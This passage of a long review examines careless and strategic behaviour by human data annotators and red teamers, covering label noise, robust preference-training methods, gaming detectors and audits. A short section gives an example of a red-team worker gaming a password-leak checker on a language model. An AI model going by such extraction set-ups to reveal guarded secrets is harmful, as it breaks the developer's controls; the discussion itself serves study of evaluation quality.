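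Workers' ratings of their own attacks need a common standard. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same model outputs and found that the choice of method could change the success rate and even which of two models looked safer. A worker who reports more successes than an automatic judge may be exaggerating or using a broader definition of harm.

### Gaming the scoring rule

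Red teamers are supposed to exploit the model, so they are gaming the task only when they exploit how the developer counts or pays for successes. This is the closest parallel to a student gaming a tutor.

Suppose a model must not reveal the password "marmalade", and the software counts any reply containing that word as a leak. A worker who already knows the password could ask what people spread on toast. If the reply mentioned marmalade, the log would record a success, although the model had revealed nothing. An honest worker might send the same message to show that the checker is faulty, so the log doesn't show the worker's motive.

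Detectors built for tutoring software would also flag legitimate red-teaming work. One of the patterns that Paquette and colleagues derived from an expert is a student entering the same wrong answer on two different steps. The equivalent in red teaming would be sending one failed message to two models, which is a sensible way to compare them.

Payment schemes can discourage some kinds of gaming. For *IH-Challenge*, the researchers added $30 to a shared bounty for each worker assigned to a given target and task type, then divided the bounty among those who succeeded. With 17 workers, a lone winner would get $510, while 17 winners would get $30 each. This encourages workers to try hard tasks and discourages them from sharing solutions. It also removes the incentive to submit many useless variations. However, a worker who searches carefully and finds nothing gets only the base pay.

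### Distress that looks like disengagement

A red teamer may slow down, choose mild topics or leave early because the material is distressing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, each by about one standard deviation. One participant stopped ten minutes early. Five had reactions that worried the researchers. One of these five began to accept the chatbot's prejudiced replies without contesting them, which could look like a lack of effort in a log.

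Distress and effort can also go together. Participants who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58), and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The study was small and had no comparison group. Its participants were attacking a prejudice against themselves, which may have made the work unusually painful, although the researchers had excluded applicants with signs of trauma.

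*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries risks beyond those of content moderation because workers have to play a malicious person and help create the harmful material. The paper cites reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red teamers.

Anthropic's workers seemed happier, with an average rating for feeling upset of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4 across 49 survey responses from 15 people. But they were reviewing other workers' conversations rather than conducting attacks, and the survey was optional. They were also paid by the hour and could preview a conversation and skip it, so the low average may reflect these protections rather than harmless work.

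Measures that protect red teamers' wellbeing can look like disengagement in the logs. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged red teamers to take breaks, go for walks and avoid topics they found upsetting. Workers who followed this advice would have long gaps in their logs and a narrow range of topics.

Comparing a worker's behaviour across topics could help distinguish self-protection from carelessness. If someone usually sends twelve messages per conversation but stops after three when the subject is sexual violence, self-protection is more likely. Carelessness is more plausible for a worker who stops after three on every topic, but distress is still possible because poor sleep or intrusive thoughts can affect later work. A skip button that required no explanation would record some decisions to avoid a topic, and workers would not have to pretend to work.

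Workers can avoid distressing tasks only if they know what to expect. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that task designers decide whether to include content warnings, sometimes without formal training or review. A worker who abandons a task soon after opening it may have only then discovered that it contains distressing content.

Distressing work may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said managers gradually moved all testing of pornographic content from men to women. A detector that counted pauses and early exits as carelessness, without allowing for the material, would probably flag women on that team more often than men.

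## What careless labels do to training data, and whether filtering helps

Careless preference labels matter to developers mainly because they affect the model trained on them. Random clicks weaken the training signal, while a habit such as picking the longer answer teaches the model a false preference. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, is a poor way to detect either problem.

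### Why agreement hides random clicks

Suppose attentive annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If one label in ten is a random click, agreement falls only to about 65%. With q as the accuracy of attentive annotators and ε as the share of random clicks, the formula is

agreement = 1/2 + 2(1 − ε)²(q − 1/2)²

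| Random clicks | Labels that pick the better answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% |
| 10% | 77% | 65% |
| 20% | 74% | 62% |
| 30% | 71% | 59% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% |

A developer can't infer from 65% agreement that a tenth of the labels are random. Agreement would also be 65% if everyone paid attention but the pairs were a little harder, so that people picked the better answer 77% of the time. Similarly, the 62% agreement in the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues could come from random clicks on a fifth of the pairs or from careful people judging close pairs.

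Random clicking is easier to find when a few people do all of it. If one annotator in ten clicks at random on every pair, that person agrees with colleagues 50% of the time, compared with 66% for an attentive annotator. After about 40 shared pairs, the gap is twice its standard error. But if everyone's attention lapses on one pair in ten, they all have the same agreement rate, so nobody stands out. A habit such as always picking the longer answer can be even harder to spot, because two people who share it agree on every pair.

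### Random clicks blur, habits bias

Adding random clicks to the Bradley–Terry model, where r is an answer's score, gives

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε) × exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) + ε/2

If the developer fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without allowing for the random clicks, the estimated gaps between scores are too small. The table compares this case with one where the careless fifth of labels always go to the longer answer. A positive gap means A is better.

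| True gap | Estimate with 20% random clicks | Estimate with 20% for the longer answer, when A is shorter | Estimate with 20% for the longer answer, when A is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.30 | 4.23 |

Random clicking shrinks the score gaps between answers, especially the large ones, but the better answer still scores higher. A habit of picking the longer answer changes the ranking. A short answer that 62% of attentive people prefer only ties with the longer one, and a short answer with a smaller advantage loses. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

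Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, draw a similar distinction for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They argue that in a simplified linear model with symmetric data, random errors weaken the learned preference without changing its direction. Errors that depend on features of the answers can pull the model towards a different preference, even when only a minority of labels are wrong.

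A reward model's preference for style doesn't prove that its annotators were careless. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after its developers added Anthropic's public preference data to its training. The earlier version scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than other text with the same measured features, and the final version scored it 0.81 points higher, so adding the human labels appears to have reduced the preference.

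### What happens when researchers add errors

Most experiments start with an existing dataset and reverse some of its labels. A random click matches the careful choice half the time by chance, so reversing 10% of labels is equivalent to replacing 20% of them with random clicks.

Luo and colleagues reversed some of the labels in 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose original labels come from AI feedback. They trained a small language model on the altered data with DPO, then used a reward model to judge its answers against those of the same model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. The model trained on altered data won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%.

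These losses are noticeable but not catastrophic, given that the first corresponds to random clicks on a fifth of all pairs. Reward models can tolerate a lot of randomness. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. Raising the random share from a quarter to a half lowered the score by about 4 points on difficult chat questions but by less than 1 on safety, so an average score can hide damage to the harder parts of a task.

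Errors that follow a pattern do much more damage than random ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a language model on two versions of Anthropic's data. In one they reversed labels at random, and in the other they reversed the labels of pairs selected by length, so that shorter answers seemed better. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

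| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing a tenth of the labels lowered performance by 1 point when the errors were random and by nearly 12 when they depended on length. The results don't fall smoothly, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the rows is large. An annotator who habitually chooses by length is right whenever that habit favours the better answer. If that is half the time, and such annotators supply 20% of the labels, 10% of all labels would be wrong because of them, all with the same bias.

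Random errors may do more harm in other kinds of human work. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined training on problems with checkable answers and found no safe level of error. Wrong answers in 20–30% of the data measurably reduced performance. This matters for projects that pay people to write reference answers, because a careless one could affect every attempt the model makes at that problem.

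### Training that allows for wrong labels

Developers can keep doubtful labels and change the training instead. In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO, which makes the model less confident in every label. A 2024 method by Chowdhury and colleagues corrects for a known share of reversed labels, ρ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, which in plain words is

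corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) × loss with the label as given − ρ × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ρ)

With 10% of labels reversed, the weights are 1.125 for the label as given and −0.125 for its reverse. On average, the second term cancels the effect of the wrong labels. When ρ is 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Estimating ρ is difficult. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimated error rates of 3.6% for the public dataset HelpSteer and 39% for Anthropic's dataset. If random clicking caused all of the 39%, annotators would have clicked at random on 78% of pairs. Much of it is more likely to be disagreement, which the paper says is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

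Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with the current preference of the model being trained. Depending on how strongly the two conflict, the model learns from the label as given, learns the reverse, or treats the pair as a tie. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A label counts in full at weight 1, counts as its reverse at 0, and has no effect at 1/2, which is the right treatment for a random click.

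Luo and colleagues compared these methods in their UltraFeedback experiment. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

| Training method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Correction for a known error rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
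| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods performed no worse as errors increased, which is a serious challenge to the case for filtering. They also outperformed ordinary DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels, perhaps because the original labels contain errors or because the methods help for other reasons.

Despite the good results, RW-DPO was poor at identifying individual errors. It reduced the weight of only 30–31% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others. At least half of the labels whose weight it reduced were correct. The method by Cho, Kim and Kim, which also reduces the weight of suspect labels, had a similar problem. When they reversed 20% of all labels, reversed labels made up 30% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights. Deleting that fifth would have removed more than two good labels for every bad one.

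When attentive people are split between two answers, it is hard to tell from a single label whether the annotator reversed it. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for this decision, assuming that reversed and faithful labels are equally common. If 60% of attentive people prefer answer A, even someone who knows that figure will be wrong at least 40% of the time. If 95% prefer A, the minimum error rate is 5%.

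These methods work less well when errors come from habit rather than chance. In experiments by Cho, Kim and Kim, Dr. DPO, a 2024 method that gives suspect pairs less influence, beat ordinary DPO at every level of random error. But when they reversed 20% of labels based on length, Dr. DPO ranked only 49.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO. A method that relies on the model's own preferences can treat labels that follow a widespread habit as correct and careful labels as errors.

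### Estimating how carefully ordinary users choose

Chatbots sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. The company can't insert gold questions or repeat pairs, because users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* proposes generating the two answers with models of different strength and checking how often each user favours the stronger one. If the population prefers the stronger model's answers with probability μ, and η is a user's attentiveness, then

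P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does so 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, that is about 37 picks against 27, so the company could tell most users of these two kinds apart. It also needs an independent estimate of μ. Without one, it couldn't tell whether a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time is fully attentive (if μ is 0.6) or mostly careless (if μ is 1).

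The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. When a fifth of the users were mostly careless, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering, although filtering by users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

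These are some of the clearest results in favour of filtering, but the simulation left out filtering's main danger, which is mistaking a difference in taste for carelessness. A reward model made all the attentive choices, so every attentive user had the same taste. This method would classify a real user as careless if they read both answers closely but preferred the weaker model's shorter replies half the time.

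### A large change after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues examined filtering in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points.

They first had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. They then calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, provided the person had rated at least five of its prompts, and compared that with random selections of the same person's ratings:

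inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance in random selections of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. At 1, their ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split annotators at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average.

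Filtering probably has a smaller effect than the headline figures. The 13-point gap is between the consistent and inconsistent halves, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, which would imply about 150 prompts, filtering changed roughly 11% of the verdicts.

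That is still a large change, but it could be for better or worse. Some of the inconsistent people may have been careless. Random ratings average about 50, which looks lenient on prompts that careful people rate at 80. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A question about how a school stores grades and a request for a pupil's personal details both concern privacy. Someone who rates them 10 and 80 looks inconsistent, while someone who gives 90 to anything about privacy looks reliable. Filtering could therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who read the request.

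Nobody had independently established how harmful the prompts were, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering on these measures improves reward models. They also found that annotators fell along a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Demographic and political measures explained little of the inconsistency, so this filter might not single out particular demographic or political groups, but it could still remove people with an unusual view of harm.

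### What filtering can remove by mistake

Filtering on agreement is especially risky for people with minority tastes. Suppose most annotators like thorough answers, a few like brief ones, and these tastes conflict on half of the pairs. Everyone follows their own taste 80% of the time. A minority annotator then agrees with a majority annotator only 32% of the time on the pairs where tastes conflict, and 68% of the time on the others. The average is 50%, the same as for someone who clicks at random. If tastes conflict on more than half of the pairs, the filter will remove the careful minority before the random clickers.

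A log-based detector could avoid this mistake because it can assess how someone worked without using the answers they chose, but it could make others. A filter on long pauses may remove slow readers, including people working in a second language, while a minimum time may remove experts who recognise an error immediately. If these people also have different preferences from other annotators, the filter removes their views from the data even though the detector never used their choices. Wrongly flagged people may also lose pay or work.

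Both kinds of filter can remove hard pairs, because annotators take longer on them and disagree about them more. Removing hard pairs from the test set can raise a reward model's score without improving the model. Suppose a model ranks 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard pairs correctly. On a test set of 70 easy and 30 hard pairs, it scores 79.5%. If the filter removes 20 of the hard pairs, the same model scores about 86%.

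Even without these biases, deleting labels loses useful information. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are random clicks, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 careful labels. Deleting everything it flags leaves 830 labels, 20 of them random. The table shows how many careful labels would provide the same amount of information, assuming the developer knows the share of random clicks and allows for it.

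| Attentive people who prefer the better answer | Keep all 1,000 labels | Delete the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 810 | 790 |
| 70% | 782 | 783 |
| 80% | 732 | 770 |
| 90% | 605 | 729 |

Filtering out flagged labels helps on clear-cut pairs, where random clicks account for many of the surprising choices. On close pairs it slightly reduces the information in the data, because losing some careful labels does more harm than removing the random ones does good. A developer could instead keep the flagged labels at a lower weight, which loses less information when the detector flags careful labels by mistake.

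### A test that would settle it

To find out whether log-based filtering helps, researchers would need a project with complete logs, unfiltered labels and some pairs whose better answer they can verify without consulting the annotators. For instance, one answer might contain a planted factual error near its end, or code that fails when run. The researchers would first compare how often flagged and unflagged labels are wrong on pairs of similar difficulty. If the flagged labels aren't wrong more often, the detector has failed.

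The researchers would then train the same model on several versions of the data:

- all the labels, with ordinary training
- all the labels, with a method such as RW-DPO
- the labels left after filtering by logs
- the labels left after removing the same number at random
- the labels left after filtering by agreement

Removing labels at random shows how much of any change comes from having fewer labels. The test pairs should be unfiltered and include hard ones. For pairs that depend on taste, researchers could ask a separate group of people to choose carefully, then check whether the model has become worse at predicting the choices of any minority among them. They should also report whose labels the filter removed, since an improvement in the average could hide a loss for slow readers.

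Detecting a benefit from filtering would take many training runs. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, reversing 10% of labels lowered the score by about 4 points, so random clicks on 10% of pairs would probably lower it by about 2. Results from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If a filter recovered half of that 2-point loss, researchers would need around a dozen runs with the filter and a dozen without to measure the gain with reasonable confidence. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on preference labels.

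## What workers do when they learn the detector

A filter that works on an existing dataset may stop working once annotators know about it. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people gain from scoring well on it.

Suppose a platform rejects any preference label made in under 30 seconds. A worker who used to click after 10 seconds now waits another 20, and the label is as poor as before. The rule still reduces the number of poor labels, because this worker can make only two a minute instead of six. With less to gain from skipping the text, they may read some of it, but they could also open a second task in another window while they wait.

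The people the rule still flags are also more likely to be careful workers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are careless. Before anyone knows about the rule, it flags 90 of them, along with 45 careful people who read fast, so one-third of the flags are wrong. If 80 of the 90 then learn to wait, the rule flags 10 careless people and the same 45 fast readers, and more than four-fifths of the flags are wrong. Careful people may be slower to adapt because they have no reason to think they look suspicious.

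### Which signals fail first

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule for judging people. Contestant learns the rule and can spend resources to change what Jury sees. Jury wants its judgment to match what Contestant was like before the change.

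*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives the usual formula for Contestant's choice. A person with features x switches to the features x′ that maximise

γf(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is 1 if the worker passes and 0 if they fail, γ is the value of passing to them, and c is the cost of the change. A worker who would otherwise fail therefore fakes the log whenever a change with c below γ would let them pass.

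*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that when a rule adds up weighted features, and each feature takes its own amount of effort to change, people change the one that raises their score most for the effort. In an invented example, workers earn 30 cents per pair and value their time at half a cent per second ($18 an hour). The platform accepts a label if its log earns at least 40 points. A careless worker has 10 points and needs 30 more.

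| Logged feature | Points | Cost of 30 more points | Most points worth buying for 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 1 each, at 0.1 cents | 3 cents | 300 |
| Time on the page | 1 per second | 15 cents | 60 |
| Right answers about the text | 10 each, after 30 seconds of reading | 45 cents | 20 |

The worker will move the mouse, because effort worth 3 cents earns 30 cents. If the platform stops counting mouse movements, the worker will wait instead. Only the questions take effort worth more than the payment for the pair, and the worker earns those points by reading the text.

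The platform could also raise its cut-off by the largest number of points that any worker would be willing to fake. If 40 was the best cut-off for people who don't fake, the new one separates the same two groups, because only workers who would have reached 40 honestly would fake enough points to reach it. In the example, the platform would need a cut-off of 340 points if it counted mouse movements and 100 if it counted only time and questions.

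This solution is hard on careful workers, who now have to fake as well. Someone with an honest score of exactly 40 would spend the whole 30 cents to reach the new cut-off. The calculation assumes that everyone faces the same costs, but a worker with a program that moves the mouse pays almost nothing. When costs follow more complex patterns, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

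### Delayed hints and an angry dog

Tutoring researchers have tested how people respond when software makes gaming harder. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) randomly assigned 60 students to two versions of a calculus tutor. In one version, the researchers asked students to request help only if they really needed it, warned them of a substantial delay, and made them wait 10 seconds for each hint. These students requested help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 in the other group.

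Overall, the two groups learned about equally. Among the 28 students who knew least at the start, those with the delay gained 4.9 points on a 28-item test and the others gained 1.8, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

A few students found another way to get help. The tutor also gave unrequested hints about half the time it had the chance, including when a student selected a new step. These students selected a step, cancelled it and selected it again until a hint appeared, which would take two tries on average. Anyone who counted only help requests would have concluded that these students had stopped abusing help.

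In 2006, Baker and colleagues instead added a cartoon dog called Scooter to the scatterplot tutor and connected it to their gaming detector. Scooter looked happy while students worked normally. If the detector found gaming, the dog looked sad and then angry, and told the student to work carefully. A student who got a right answer by gaming had to do extra exercises on the material they had skipped, so gaming no longer saved work.

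Observers saw 33% of students gaming without Scooter and 18% with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Students who gamed with Scooter did so as much as those who gamed without it, and average learning did not change. The experiment suggests that some students stopped gaming, but the evidence is weaker than later summaries imply. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, for example, write in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning.

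A comparison of learning among students who had Scooter was more encouraging. The third of students who received the most exercises improved more than the rest, although heavy gamers usually learn less. But the number of exercises was not assigned at random, so something else about these students may explain their improvement.

Baker and colleagues chose not to measure gaming with the detector in this experiment, even though it was already analysing every student's log. The detector also controlled Scooter the dog, which gave students a reason to change the behaviour it measured. A student who noticed that pausing before each guess kept Scooter happy could have lowered their detected gaming while guessing just as often. Scooter's messages and exercises could also have changed students' timing and errors for reasons unrelated to gaming. Using observers instead avoided these problems, although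 the observers could presumably see which students had Scooter on their screens.

### Gaming to get caught

*The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) reports a replication in the Philippines with a very different result. Scooter was given to about half of the 126 Quezon City students in whom absorption was associated with higher carelessness scores. Students with Scooter spent 18.8% of their time gaming, compared with 12.0% for those without it (p = 0.05). Many students said they had gamed on purpose to get the extra exercises, which they regarded as help. In the American study, by contrast, the students who received the most interventions liked Scooter least.

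The size of the increase is uncertain. The reported standard deviations would give a t-statistic of about 10, but the paper reports 1.99, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Rodrigo and colleagues also appear to have measured gaming with the same detector that controlled the dog. If students were trying to trigger the detector, the result may reflect their interest in the exercises more than how they would otherwise have worked.

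The exercises had no clear effect on learning. Students who received two to four of them gained 52 percentage points between the tests, compared with 36 for those who received more and 31 for those who received fewer, but these differences could be due to chance. The schools also differed in how much students gamed. *Comparing Disengaged Behavior* reports that gaming in the same tutor took up 10.7% of students' time in the Philippines and 5.3% in the United States.

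Whether annotators try to avoid or trigger a flag depends on what they think of the consequence. If a platform sent flagged annotators to a well-paid training session, some might try to get flagged.

### Removing the chance to game

Vanacore and colleagues review two studies in which showing students graphs of their own behaviour reduced gaming. Neither study measured learning, and students could have changed their behaviour just to improve the graph.

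In their own study, they examined whether students who tend to game the system would do better with different software. A randomised trial had assigned each of 1,976 seventh-graders to one of four algebra programs. One version of ASSISTments provided hints and feedback immediately, while another withheld them until the end of each problem set and accepted only one answer per question. The other two programs were games, *From Here to There!* and *DragonBox*.

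Researchers could observe gaming only in the version with immediate help. They applied the expert's 13 patterns to that version's logs, then used students' earlier test scores and other background data to estimate how much students in the other groups would have gamed if they had used it.

Compared with immediate help, delayed help lowered final scores by about 0.10 standard deviations for students with an average tendency to game. The loss was smaller for students more inclined to game, and only about the top 5% seemed to benefit from the delay. Vanacore and colleagues estimated about a 10% chance that the delay's apparent advantage for gamers was really a disadvantage. *DragonBox* raised scores by about 0.08 standard deviations regardless of students' tendency to game, but *From Here to There!* seemed to be worse than immediate help for heavy gamers.

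The delayed version prevented students from guessing until the program accepted an answer, so a gaming detector would have found little. But the average student learned less, so a developer who judged the change by the fall in detected gaming would have wrongly considered it a success.

### Looking busy

The best evidence on AI trainers comes from workers' own accounts. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes a job of matching images and writing long prompts for image generators. The company required workers to use software that tracked their time and scored their productivity. According to Salomons, mouse movement counted as work, and workers who scored below 65% risked having their access to tasks restricted.

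Salomons began moving the mouse slowly around the desk while reading and between sentences while typing. He also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because they would lower his score no matter how well he did them.

Moving the mouse made the log less accurate without necessarily affecting the work. Avoiding reading tasks may have done more harm, because it leaves those tasks to people who don't know about the score, don't care about it, or have found a way to fake activity. Reviewers who check those tasks might then find a lot of careless work that the score had helped cause.

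This is one person's account of an unnamed company, and he may have been wrong about how the software calculated the score. But other workers describe similar pressure. In the 凤凰网 translation, the television writer who turned off the tracker while reading instructions also turned it off after exceeding the time limit, then finished the task unpaid. The tracker displayed a prompt to check whether he was still working if he didn't type for several minutes. He had seen colleagues mention in a chat channel that a difficult task had taken too long, and by the next day they were gone from the project.

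Salomons added activity to the log, while the television writer removed time from it. Both were doing the work, but their attempts to avoid looking lazy made their logs misleading. These accounts can't show how common such behaviour is, since people with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist or write a blog post. Still, Mercor checks for simulated activity, which suggests that companies expect it. Hubstaff also offers activity levels and "fraud detection" on its *AI time tracking* page, which is aimed at companies with AI teams, including those that label data.

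Unrecorded work can also make other people look slow. If several workers spend four hours on a task but record three, someone who records all four appears to take a third longer than usual. Comparing workers with the norm for each task improved the gaming scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but here it would make every honest worker look slow. Managers might also conclude that three hours is enough. Almost everyone interviewed for the 凤凰网 article said time limits became shorter as projects went on, although nobody has shown that unrecorded work was the reason.

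### Asking a chatbot

Workers who share information can recognise gold questions that a platform reuses. Language models can now complete surveys convincingly. Both developments weaken checks that used to require a worker's attention.

Two estimates suggest that chatbot use was already common in 2023. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. They based this on keystroke logs and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries. In a later study with other colleagues, they estimated that about 30% of workers used one for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to.

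Both figures are old, and models have become much better since. They also come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. In a preference task, a chatbot saves only reading time, but its use is harder to detect because a copied choice leaves no text to analyse.

A chatbot lowers the cost of faking several signals at once. A worker who pastes in two answers and copies the verdict can pass questions about the text, agree with other annotators and choose correctly on clear-cut pairs. Waiting for the reply also adds some time to the log. In the earlier example, questions about the text deterred faking because each one took 30 seconds of reading. If a chatbot reduces that to 5 seconds, 30 points cost 7.5 cents instead of 45, and faking becomes profitable.

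Chatbots can also help workers understand the rules. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) studies what happens when people ask a language model how to get a better result from a decision rule, such as which features to put the most effort into.

### Keeping the rules secret

Faking takes more effort when the detector is secret, because workers waste some of that effort on the wrong things. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* cites field evidence from Björkegren and colleagues that people sometimes change their features in the wrong direction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the model to people whose behavioural biases keep them from responding to a rule in their own best interest.

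Careful workers also have to guess how platforms measure them. Josh Dzieza writes, in a passage reproduced by Longreads, that earning decent money depends partly on satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Complaints in the Communications Workers of America report also include unclear evaluation metrics. A worker who suspects that pauses count against them may rush a task that the platform would have given them time to finish.

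Secrets are also hard to keep when thousands of people can compare experiences. Workers in the 凤凰网 article discussed projects on public forums despite confidentiality agreements. They invented second code names for the projects, such as "Poe" for "Raven". If a platform removes people soon after slow tasks, the others can work out that speed matters without seeing the rule.

A company can tell workers what it records without telling them how it uses the data. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI responded to five European privacy complaints about its Outlier platform in October 2026 by saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Keeping the exact cut-off secret probably delays workers' adaptation, but is unlikely to prevent it if they know the software records something as easy to fake as mouse movement.

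### Random audits

Audits chosen at random after the work is finished are harder to prepare for. Nothing on the screen shows which pairs will be audited, so workers can't save their effort for those.

Experts and careful annotators often disagree on close pairs, so a reliable audit should use clear-cut pairs or ask workers to explain their choices.

In the 30-cent example, suppose careful work takes 60 seconds and careless work takes 10, so carelessness saves 25 cents of time per pair. On clear-cut pairs, careful workers fail 5% of audits and random clickers fail 50%. An audit system removes the incentive to click at random if

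audit rate × (0.50 − 0.05) × penalty ≥ 25 cents

If the platform audits 2% of pairs, the penalty has to be about $28. If it audits 10%, about $5.60 is enough. In both cases, a careful worker loses an average of nearly 3 cents per pair, or 9% of their pay, because the audit sometimes fails them by mistake. More frequent audits allow smaller penalties, but only a more accurate audit would reduce that average loss.

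The calculation covers only random clicking. A worker who copies a chatbot's choices may fail no more audits than a careful worker, so the platform would have to check how the worker made those choices, for instance by asking about them in a short call.

### Making honest work cheaper

A developer can choose signals that are hard to fake. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, Ben took about 50 seconds on every pair. He could easily learn to wait longer for longer texts, and a simple program could calculate the delay. Slowing down on close pairs would be harder, because he would have to read the pairs or ask a chatbot to find out which ones were close.

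Making cheating harder can reduce it without eliminating it. In the later study by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut estimated use by about half. Such obstacles also hinder honest workers, including those who draft their work in another program.

How workers respond also depends on how much effort it takes to do the task properly. *How Strategic Agents Respond* distinguishes features whose improvement makes a person better qualified from those that only make them look better. For annotators, reading the whole text is an example of the first kind and moving the mouse is an example of the second. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose real improvement when it is easy and manipulation when improvement is hard.

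Realistic time limits and clear instructions can reduce gaming by annotators without any change to the detector. The retail specialist in the 凤凰网 article, for instance, turned to chatbots after repeated cuts to the time limit. A better detector might have caught this, but the specialist might not have needed chatbots with a longer limit. Time limits are also easier to test than most detectors, since a platform could randomly assign workers to different limits and compare the quality of their work.

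### Retraining the detector

Developers already need to refit detectors because of detector rot, and workers' adaptation gives them another reason. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) models the interaction as a repeated game in which the developer announces a rule, a person responds to it, and the developer can change the rule before the next person arrives.

In practice, it is hard to find out which of the detector's judgments were wrong. If a platform retrains the detector only on workers it has caught, the detector will learn to recognise old tricks, because the training data contains no examples of tricks that evaded detection. The platform needs new labels for a random sample of workers, including some the detector classified as careful.

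Retraining also can't recover information that is no longer in the log. Once careless workers wait as long as careful ones read, no rule based on times and clicks can separate them. Adding new signals may help for a while, but workers will adapt to those too if they are easy to fake.

### Separating enforcement from evaluation

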